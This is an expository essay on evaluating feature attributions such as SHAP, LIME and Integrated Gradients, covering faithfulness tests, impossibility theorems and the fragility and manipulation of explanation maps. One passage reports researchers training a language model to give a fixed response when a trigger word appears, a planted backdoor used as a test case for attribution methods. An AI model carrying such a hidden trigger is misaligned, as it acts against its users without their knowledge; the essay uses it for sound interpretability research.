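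Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because the tester must compute attributions for the whole training set and then train many new networks. Cai and colleagues suggest retraining only the last layer of the original network, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual time, which is about 100 times faster. This also keeps the test closer to the network being explained. But the frozen layers still were not trained on altered images, so some of the original flaw presumably returns.

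Another approach is to fill the gaps with something realistic, for instance with a generative model. Cai and colleagues object that the tester then loses control over what goes into the image. The filling may also differ from the attribution's own baseline, so the test would use a different comparison from the one the attribution describes. (A developer can also train the original model on masked inputs from the start, which makes removal legitimate for that model.)

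### Models built to have known answers

A tester can avoid much of this by building a model whose behaviour is known in advance, as in the comparison with additive terms described earlier. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to other behaviours. It uses small neural networks with weights set by hand so that each network tests one behaviour. In one network, some features cancel the effect of others. In another, a yes/no feature changes the weight of a continuous one. In a third, a value of zero is itself meaningful, as it is for heart rate. The mean squared errors against the expected attributions were as follows.

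| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |

Every method handles a weighted sum, but none is best in all other cases. When two features cancel out, the gradients inside the network drop to zero, so gradient-based methods attribute nothing to either feature. Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between their results (0.470 and 0.055) comes from how they estimate them.

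Lee and colleagues also trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. On the version that did this most reliably, removing one word at a time put all the attribution on the trigger. Shapley sampling put 67% there, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. Delaunay also planted rules, and found that the output scale can matter a lot. When either of two conditions was enough to trigger an answer, SHAP applied to probabilities recovered 57% to 82% of the interactions, depending on the model. Applied to log-odds, which do not flatten near certainty, it recovered 89% to 100%.

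Tests like these are good at catching software mistakes. The attribution method DeepLIFT should have had an error of zero on one of the handcrafted networks, but its implementation in Captum, a popular library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place, and correcting it eliminated the error.

Even so, Lee and colleagues' answer key depends on a choice of baseline, usually zero, and on a way of dividing interactions. Some of Shapley sampling's error of 0.073 may only reflect a different division. Good results on a handcrafted network don't guarantee good results on a large trained one. Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on trained networks, but a trained network may have learned a slightly different rule from the one in the answer key.

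### Criteria that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (November 2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they use infidelity, which is the average squared error when the attribution is used to predict how the output changes, so lower values are better.

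Their example is a model with four features that scores 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and removing features 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 and 1. With only two features present, the model scores 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Three attributions can be compared on this model, using the top two features of each for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

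| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best by one measure. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features are nearly useless by themselves, and removing both does less damage than removing features 3 and 4.

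Interactions between features cause the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In an additive model without interactions, removing a set of features takes away exactly what the set would contribute alone, so the two measures always agree on which set is better.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of numbers does not determine what that claim is. They advise first deciding what the explanation claims, based on its form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. If a reader will take the listed features as enough to produce the output, sufficiency is the right kind of test. If the claim is that the output depended on those features, comprehensiveness fits better. If the numbers are supposed to predict changes in the output, infidelity fits better.

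They test this on the notices in which American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show how the refused applicant fell short of approval.

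Shanklin and colleagues find it harder to say how a notice should treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's formula assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If an applicant has two factors and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing one alone does nothing, so both would be ranked as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule, and I doubt there is one.

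### Explanations that lean on the output

An attribution method sees the model's output before it explains it, so it might produce a rationalisation. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this explanatory inversion and try to measure it with two quantities. Reliance, R, is the correlation between the change in a feature's attribution and the change in the output when someone perturbs that feature. Their faithfulness score, F, averages the effects of masking each feature, with the attributions as weights. The inversion score combines them:

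IS = √[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ]

It is meant to run from 0 for an ideal explanation to 1 for pure rationalisation.

To provoke inversion, they change an irrelevant feature at test time so that it correlates with the answer. The tabular data have six features, two of which determine the target, and one of the other four becomes a noisy copy of the target. The images show circles and squares, and every square gets a bright pixel in the top left corner. The text model detects "apple" or "banana", and they add "peach" to most sentences that contain either word.

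All the methods had inversion scores above zero at the start, and the scores rose when the irrelevant feature appeared. For SHAP, the score rose from 25.7% to 42.3% on a small neural network with tabular data and from 46.4% to 62.8% on images. For LIME on text, it hardly changed. On the tabular network, the similarity between SHAP's attributions and the true importances fell only from 88.4% to 83.3%, so the attributions changed much less than the inversion score suggests.

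The measure itself is doubtful. In the loan model, each extra 1,000 dollars of debt lowers both the score and the SHAP value of debt by 1. The correlation is perfect, so SHAP would get the worst possible reliance for debt even though it recovers the model's terms exactly. (Tan and colleagues define a higher R as meaning less inversion, but treat it as meaning more in their score and results.) The published formula for F also multiplies signed attributions by unsigned effects, so it penalises negative attributions even when they are correct.

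The test has another weakness. Exact interventional SHAP assigns zero attribution to a feature that the model ignores, as with the unused copy earlier. If SHAP assigns weight to the bright pixel, either the estimate is poor or the network responds to a pixel that never appeared in its training data. If the network does respond, the attribution is faithful and the experiment has the same flaw as a removal test.

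Tan and colleagues' repair, Reproduce-by-Poking, perturbs each feature slightly without changing the prediction and records the average change δ in its attribution. It then divides the attribution by 1 + λδ, where λ sets the strength of the correction, so unstable attributions shrink. This lowered SHAP's inversion score on the unaltered images from 46.4% to 14.4%. The irrelevant feature still raised the scores, on average by 1.8 percentage points less than without the repair, but in four of the 15 combinations of model and method it raised them more. The repair can also shrink the attribution of a feature that the model relies on, because that attribution can be unstable too.

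### Intervening inside a language model

Another way to test an attribution is to change a feature inside a working model and see what happens. Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 32,768 features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept.

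They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these features and predicts whether a film review is positive, in two versions, one linear and one a small neural network. They computed SHAP values for the probe's output and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. Then they selected 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. They increased each feature in turn at the last word of a sentence, fed the altered activity back into GPT-2, and measured how much this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

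| Rank correlation with the measured effect | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, its own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP values correlated moderately with the size of the effects but not with their direction. The linear probe's own weights correlated with direction but not with size. After correction for multiple tests, the only statistically significant values in the table were SHAP's two correlations with size and the weights' correlation with direction.

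The averaged SHAP values unsurprisingly failed to predict direction. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature's average in the test sentences and its average in the baseline. Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so this difference is mostly due to chance in sampling and can have either sign. Increasing a feature moves the probe's output in the direction given by the sign of its weight, regardless of this difference.

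SHAP values for single sentences avoid this averaging, and they predicted direction better when Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off one at a time, but the correlations were only 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one. In the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed much more closely with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

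They also edited sentences to create a known change. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the changed features, scoring 0.792, where chance is 0.5. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.520.

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested only one model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task, so their findings may not generalise. When they repeated the main test on random samples of 20 features, no result remained significant after correction. The small samples may be the reason, since the average correlation with size for the linear probe was about the same as before. A larger limitation is that the SHAP values explain the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2. The probe may use information that GPT-2 does not use to predict the next word, in which case even a perfectly faithful attribution for the probe would fail this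 test.

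## Do SHAP values show how a model responds to small changes?

SHAP values generally do not show how a model responds to small changes. For the model f = 2x and a baseline with a mean of 0, the output at x = −1 is −2 and the average output is 0, so the SHAP value of x is −2. This value is negative only because x is below average, and raising x would still raise f. Similarly, the refused loan applicant's income had a SHAP value of −5, but more income would have raised the score.

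In this model you can recover the slope by dividing the SHAP value by the input's deviation from the baseline mean, since −2 / −1 = 2. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) uses a similar measure to see whether an input and an output tend to rise together. It multiplies each SHAP value by the sign of the input's deviation and averages the products over many samples.

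The division gives the slope only because f is linear. On a curve, a SHAP value is the curve's height at x minus its average height, and neither height determines the slope. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example g = x₁ − x₂² at x₂ = 4, where the slope in x₂ is −8. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13 and the SHAP value is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the SHAP value is +12. Dividing these values by the distance of x₂ from its mean gives −6 and −12, which have the right sign but the wrong size. The sign can also be wrong. At x₂ = 3.6 with the narrower spread, the SHAP value is 0.04 and the distance is 0.1, so the division gives +0.4, while the slope is −7.2.

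A feature can also matter a lot without having a single direction of effect, as when the output depends on x² and x is spread around 0. *φ-Table* (2025) tested this on artificial data by ranking features by their average absolute SHAP value and then fitting a linear model to find their directions. The linear model always gave the truly linear features the correct sign, but many of the other top-ranked features had no clear direction.

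SHAP values are differences in a model's output, so it is fair to say that nobody should expect them to be slopes. But people do use them to decide which features to change, and a cleverer way of reading them might still reveal how the model responds to small changes.

### A theorem about local behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting SHAP values can reliably show how a model responds to small changes when the model could be any of a rich class. They frame this as a hypothesis test. The user knows the input x, the baseline and the attribution, but not the model, and must choose between two descriptions of how the output behaves while feature j stays within a distance δ of its current value. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises at a certain rate as the feature increases, and the alternative that it falls. The user may apply any rule to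 choose, including dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline or flipping a coin.

Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability of choosing the alternative when it is true.

Both are worst cases: each is the lowest probability over all the models that fit the description. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and picks the alternative 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. For every complete and linear attribution method, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the theorem states that

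specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule has a better trade-off than guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the baseline must sometimes put feature j outside the interval of interest, and a single training example outside it is enough. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that follow either description inside the interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, compute such piecewise-linear functions, so reasonably large networks meet the second assumption.

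A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The straight model is f(x) = x. The peaked model rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Both models equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. Near the input, however, the straight model has a slope of 1 and the peaked model a slope of −2. A rule that uses only the attribution must output "falling" with the same probability r for both models, so its sensitivity is at most r and its specificity at most 1 − r.

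Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two local behaviours, there are two models that behave in those ways near x but have the same SHAP values. To build each model for a single feature, they keep the chosen behaviour in an interval around x, attach straight lines at its edges, and tilt one line until the average output over the baseline gives the desired attribution. Tilting the line changes this average because the baseline has some probability outside the interval. For several features, they add up one function per feature, and because SHAP is linear, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. The counterexamples are therefore additive models without interactions. SHAP correctly recovers the value of each term at x, relative to its baseline average, but this value doesn't determine the term's slope.

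The theorem covers two common uses of attributions. For recourse, the user wants to know whether raising a feature a little would give a higher output on average than lowering it. For spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, the user wants to know whether changing the feature affects the output at all. Users cannot reliably answer either question from attributions, because the theorem shows that models with different answers can have the same attributions. So a positive attribution does not guarantee that raising the feature helps, and an attribution of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no local effect. These failures can occur at any input, whereas the conflict between recourse and continuity that Fokkema and colleagues prove arises near a decision boundary.

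Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover that study, because the theorem requires features with more than a few possible values and a criterion is either applied or not. But the earlier example of two contributions that cancel shows that the same inference can fail for features with only two values.

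### Errors on average

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also work out an average. They consider the models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a fixed power n of at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is x = 1, and the baseline average of Xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. If the baseline has mean 0, the attribution and the slope are

φ = a · (1 − E[Xⁿ]) − 1

f′(1) = n·a − 1

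The attribution is positive only if a exceeds 1/(1 − E[Xⁿ]), which is more than 2, while the slope is positive whenever a exceeds 1/n, which is at most ½. The signs therefore disagree whenever a is between ½ and 2, which happens 28.6% of the time. For example, if n = 2, a = 1 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the SHAP value is −0.64 and the slope is +1.

The proof that SHAP values have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time requires the baseline to have mean 0, but the published result omits this condition. With n = 2 and a single baseline value of 0.9, the signs disagree less than 1% of the time. The error rate depends heavily on the set-up, and an average over simple polynomials is also weak evidence about trained networks.

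The gradient is better than SHAP at showing how a model responds to a change, if the change is small enough. By the definition of a slope, a small step α changes the output by about α times the slope, with an error that shrinks faster than α. The gradient can therefore distinguish a model whose output hardly moves from one whose output moves by more than a set amount. SHAP can fail to do this however small the step is, because its values also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input x.

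Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a single step size across a whole class of models, but their proof only shows that each model has some step size small enough for the result to hold. A differentiable function can be flat at x and rise steeply very close to it, so a guarantee for the whole class also needs a limit on how quickly the models' slopes can change.

### Experiments on trained networks

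Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test examples.

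To find the true response, they moved one feature at a time to 20 evenly spaced values, up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction, and ran the network on each. For recourse, the correct label was "up" if the raised values gave a higher average output than the lowered ones, and the test predicted "up" if the attribution exceeded a threshold. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied by more than a cut-off that 80% of comparison cases stayed below, and the test used the attribution's absolute value. Repeating this with 40 thresholds gives an ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate and follows the diagonal for random guessing.

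SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but in many other cases they did not. This version of LIME used small random changes around the input, which makes it similar to a smoothed gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for the slope at x to hold over the whole interval. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test also put SHAP at a disadvantage, because it checked single pixels while the software estimated SHAP values by hiding blocks of them.

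The recourse test uses the attribution's raw value, a weakness the theorem does not share. In a linear model with both positive and negative weights, on data spread symmetrically around the mean, the sign of a SHAP value matches the sign of the slope only half the time. This test would therefore put SHAP on the diagonal, even though dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean would recover every slope. The experiment shows that a common way of reading SHAP values fails, but it does not show that the values contain no information about direction.

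The same point probably explains why Integrated Gradients generally did better in their experiments with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, which was the mean in the rescaled tabular data. No feature can lie below its minimum, so with that baseline a positive attribution means the slope is positive on average along the path.

### How far the theorem reaches

If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply. Dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's difference from its baseline mean then gives the exact slope, so specificity and sensitivity are both 1, as long as that difference is not zero.

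The bound still holds if we rule out steep functions. Suppose the slope can never exceed 1 in either direction. In the one-dimensional example, an attribution of 1 would then mean the model rises steadily, because it could not otherwise get from 0 to 1 in that distance. But an attribution of 0 fits both a model that dips to −0.5 halfway and comes back up, and one that climbs to 0.5 and comes back down. Specificity and sensitivity measure the worst case, so this ambiguity is enough for the bound to hold. A user who knew the slope limit could learn something from large SHAP values, but small ones would not show the direction.

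Only tests on real models can show how close they come to the easy cases. In *InstaSHAP* (2025), Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data to check whether SHAP gives an adequate explanation. On a dataset of forest cover types, a neural network reached 80.4% accuracy and an additive model without interactions reached 72.4%. On photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 65.0% and 33.2%. These gaps indicate that the networks use interactions that one number per feature cannot show. SHAP values can still misrepresent the slopes of a model that passes this check, because the counterexamples in the theorem are additive. The user would also need to know that each feature's curve is fairly straight.

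### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's behaviour on other inputs. They start with the class of models that the recipient considers possible and keep those that give the observed output at x. The explanation is informative if it narrows these down to a set that is less able to fit random labels.

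Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each of n randomly drawn inputs is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and the complexity reflects how well the best function in the class matches those labels, averaged over many draws. An explanation that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out nothing.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
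|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function with bounded output | a function whose slopes are limited in size and in how fast they change |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or an additive model built from such trees | a decision tree of limited depth, given enough random points |

For gradients, the proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny neighbourhood of x, so that it has the required slope there but keeps its values at all n points. This works even if the model is known to stay very close to a straight line, because small, steep wiggles can produce any slope. Limiting the slopes alone doesn't prevent this, but also limiting how fast they change does. Gradients are also informative for every differentiable function with limited slopes if the explanation includes a guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within a stated radius of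 x.

Exact SHAP values at x may not show how a model responds to small changes, even though SHAP uses the model's behaviour over much of the input space. They depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. With continuous features, a randomly drawn input almost never shares an exact value with x. A deep tree can therefore produce the required SHAP values at x and still fit any labels at the random points. The same argument works for additive models built from deep trees. SHAP gives the correct height of each curve at x, but the curve may jump right next to x.

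Even the positive result for shallow trees has little to do with slopes. SHAP values satisfy completeness, so subtracting them from f(x) gives the model's average output. The proof shows that a shallow tree cannot always both fit the random labels and have that average. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are unsuited to audits, regulation and high-risk uses unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation changes slowly around the input. This is convincing for an auditor who must allow for any model, but less so for a developer who can measure the model's curvature, because training may produce functions with much less curvature than the theorem allows for. They note that some accurate image classifiers have low curvature, and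 that their theory does not yet measure how informative explanations are for such models.

### Slopes, totals and removals

According to a related theorem, an attribution cannot both show a model's slopes and add up to its output. The slopes are constant within each linear piece of a ReLU network, so an attribution that shows them should be constant there too. But the entries of a complete attribution sum to the output minus a fixed average, so they must change when the output changes, as it does within any piece that isn't flat.

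Srinivas and Fleuret's *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves this for a looser kind of completeness, which requires only that some formula recovers the output from the attribution and the input. For f = 2x, the slope of 2 would be complete because multiplying it by x gives the output. A linear piece with d features has d weights and an intercept, or d + 1 numbers, while an attribution has only d. If the attribution depends continuously on the weights and the intercept, different pieces must therefore share an attribution, and no formula can return the right output for all of them. The theorem has exceptions, such as ReLU networks without intercepts and, when there is a baseline, inputs on the same linear piece as the baseline.

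Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ while both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ once both exceed 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). At both inputs the model responds three times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂, but at (1.5, 1.5) x₁ gets the smaller number because most of the path from the baseline lies where x₂ has the larger coefficient. Their solution gives credit to the network's intercepts as well as its inputs. This satisfies both requirements but requires an extra number for every intercept.

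*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the gradient, all fit a linear function to the model in a neighbourhood of altered inputs. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit. The gradient corresponds to a fit on tiny random changes to the input, and Kernel SHAP to a fit on inputs with groups of features set to zero.

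Their "no free lunch" theorem applies only to models that no linear function matches everywhere. Let D be the smallest worst-case error of any linear function. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error reaches at least D. Otherwise its error would be below D everywhere, which contradicts the definition of D. This theorem is weaker than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it is nearly true by definition and the bad neighbourhood may be far from x.

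Experiments by Han and colleagues are more useful for choosing a method, and they suggest that SHAP values better show the effect of removing a feature than of changing it slightly. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If a ranking is good, this should barely change the output. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods when they set those features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad were best when they added random noise instead.

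### Querying the model instead

Anyone who can run the model can measure its response to a small change directly. For the refused loan applicant, one extra evaluation shows that raising income from 40 to 41 raises the score from 30 to 30.5.

It takes more evaluations to check that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for this, provided the model's slope never exceeds a known limit L. Suppose the output is either zero throughout a range of length δ or reaches at least ε somewhere in it. Evaluate the model at n random points, and report an effect if any output is above zero. This never gives a false alarm. If the output does reach ε at some point, it stays above zero for a distance of ε/L on each side, which is a share 2ε/(Lδ) of the range. The probability that at least one of the n points lands there is

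sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If several features can change together, the share is raised to the power of the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark that covers 10 pixels, with L = 1, changes of up to 5% in each pixel and an effect of 1% on the output. The share is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. They estimate that over 90% sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 evaluations, though their formula gives about 22,000.

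The formula underestimates the number of evaluations needed if the effect is greatest at the edge of the range, because part of the interval around that point lies outside the range. In the worst case, with the peak in a corner, the share drops to 0.2¹⁰ and random sampling needs about 22 million evaluations. A regular grid that splits each pixel's range into three equal parts and includes every combination of their midpoints avoids this problem. Every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a grid point in every pixel, which is less than ε/L = 0.01, so evaluating the model at all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 grid points is certain to find the effect.

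The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of choosing queries can avoid this in the worst case. The limit L is also often unknown for a real network, and without it a finite number of queries cannot rule out a narrow spike between the points. But for one feature, the same grid needs only three evaluations. By comparison, the SHAP estimates in Bilodeau and colleagues' tabular experiments used 50,000 altered inputs for each example, combining 100 baseline samples with 500 subsets of features.

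## How much does an attribution change when the input barely changes?

An attribution can change almost completely when the input barely changes, even if the model's output stays nearly the same. Often this happens because the model's function bends or jumps near the input. Random sampling and the choice of baseline can also contribute.

To measure the effect, divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input. An attribution is Lipschitz continuous if this ratio never exceeds some constant K:

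‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, where the bars denote ordinary straight-line length. In the loan model, raising debt from 20 to 21 moves its SHAP value from −8 to −9. No other change of the same size moves the SHAP values further, so K = 1. The gradient is the same for every applicant, so its K is 0.

Plain continuity is weaker, requiring only that φ(x′) approach φ(x) as x′ approaches x, at any speed. Suppose the bank also deducts 10 points from anyone whose debt exceeds 20. The SHAP value of debt now falls by about 10 between debts of 20 and 20.01, which is a ratio of about 1,000. Between 20 and 20.001 the ratio is about 10,000, and it keeps growing as the gap shrinks. SHAP isn't even continuous for this model, because the drop stays near 10 however small the gap gets.

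### Robust explanations can be useless

The case for robustness is that two people with nearly the same finances should get nearly the same reasons for a decision. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou give a medical example in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). A doctor might decide where to take a biopsy based on the region an attribution highlights in an image, and it would be alarming if the attribution highlighted a different region in a visually identical image.

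But an attribution that gives everyone the same numbers is perfectly robust, and it reveals nothing about how the model treats different people. And if a model changes sharply, a faithful explanation should too. With the 10-point penalty, applicants with debts of 20 and 20.01 get different scores for a real reason. SHAP values add up to the score minus the average, so they have to jump when the score jumps. (Continuity can also conflict with recourse, even for models that are themselves continuous.)

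In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) think that whether an explanation should be more robust than the model it explains depends on its purpose. A developer debugging an image classifier wants to see the background noise it reacts to. For someone who wants to understand the subject of the images, they would require explanations to be more robust than the model, because that person needs the features the classifier uses consistently. That seems reasonable, but such an explanation leaves out part of what the model does.

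### Early experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs that a network classified correctly, altering the photographs without changing the predicted label. Randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the attribution maps changed little. Deliberate changes of the same size altered the maps much more, and in one case moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

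Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input for the point with the largest ratio of change in attribution to change in input. In one example, a network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an almost identical photograph 0.7307, but the two gradient maps looked very different. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME and SHAP less robust than gradient-based methods. However, in several experiments they tested LIME and SHAP on random forests, whose output changes in steps, so a faithful attribution should produce large ratios there.

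In 2019 came a more alarming result. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), could choose in advance what the explanation would look like. They altered an image x to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖φ(x′) − target‖² + γ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first part moves the attribution of the altered image x′ towards a target map, the second keeps the network's outputs close to their original values, and γ sets the balance between them. An altered photograph of a dog could then receive the attribution map of a cat, or a map that spelled out a message about manipulation. The experiments covered 100 images for each of six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

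### Why curvature matters

The gradient of f = x₁² + x₂² can change direction while the output stays fixed. At (0.1, 0) the output is 0.01 and the gradient is (0.2, 0), so all the weight is on x₁. At (0, 0.1) the output is still 0.01, but the gradient is (0, 0.2), so all the weight is on x₂. The two points are a quarter of the way apart on a small circle of inputs with the same output, and the gradient is always at right angles to that circle.

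Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version for the gradient scaled to length 1. As you move along a surface of constant output, the scaled gradient changes by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled. A circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius, so it is 10 here. Over a quarter of the circle, a distance of 0.157, the bound is 1.57 and the actual change is 1.41.

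In a ReLU network, these surfaces have kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the attribution from a copy of the network in which a smooth curve replaces each ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

A smaller β rounds the kinks more, and the bound shrinks in proportion to β. Smoothing with β around 1 largely undid the manipulations. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed attribution directly, but with much less success. However, the attribution now describes the smoothed copy, while the original network still makes the decisions.

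High-dimensional inputs make the problem worse. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a single unit g(w · x) whose weight vector w has length 1, and move each of its d inputs by ε in the direction that raises w · x. If the weights are of equal size, w · x rises by ε√d. That is 10ε for 100 inputs and 100ε for 10,000, so invisible changes to single pixels can add up to a large change in w · x. This fits their finding that explanations were less fragile on the small CIFAR-10 images. Changing the pixels' importance ranking takes several units with different weights, though, because a single unit's gradient is always proportional to w.

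Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient map correctly shows the network's slopes at both inputs, and that the fragility is in the network.

### Sampling noise and the baseline

LIME and Kernel SHAP can give different attributions each time they run, even when the input and model stay the same. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design, because it draws new variations of the input on each run. Kernel SHAP has the same problem when it samples subsets of features.

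This noise can ruin a measurement of robustness. Suppose two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.02. If the second run instead uses an input 0.001 away, the ratio of attribution change to input change is about 20, even if the underlying attribution is constant. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) explains the same 120 cases with SHAP and LIME, using several random seeds to measure how much the attributions vary between runs. It then groups numerical features into bins and compares the results. The predicted class changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but most cases got a materially different SHAP attribution. For LIME, the change in several conditions was no larger than the variation between runs, so without repeated runs it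 would have looked like an effect of binning.

The baseline is a separate cause. In an additive model without interactions, a new baseline shifts every applicant's SHAP values by the same constants, so robustness stays the same. Interactions change this. For f = x₁ · x₂ with independent features that average m₁ and m₂, the SHAP value of x₁ is

φ₁ = ½ · (x₁ − m₁) · (x₂ + m₂)

At x₂ = 1, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises this value by 0.1 if m₂ is 1, but by 0.5 if m₂ is 9.

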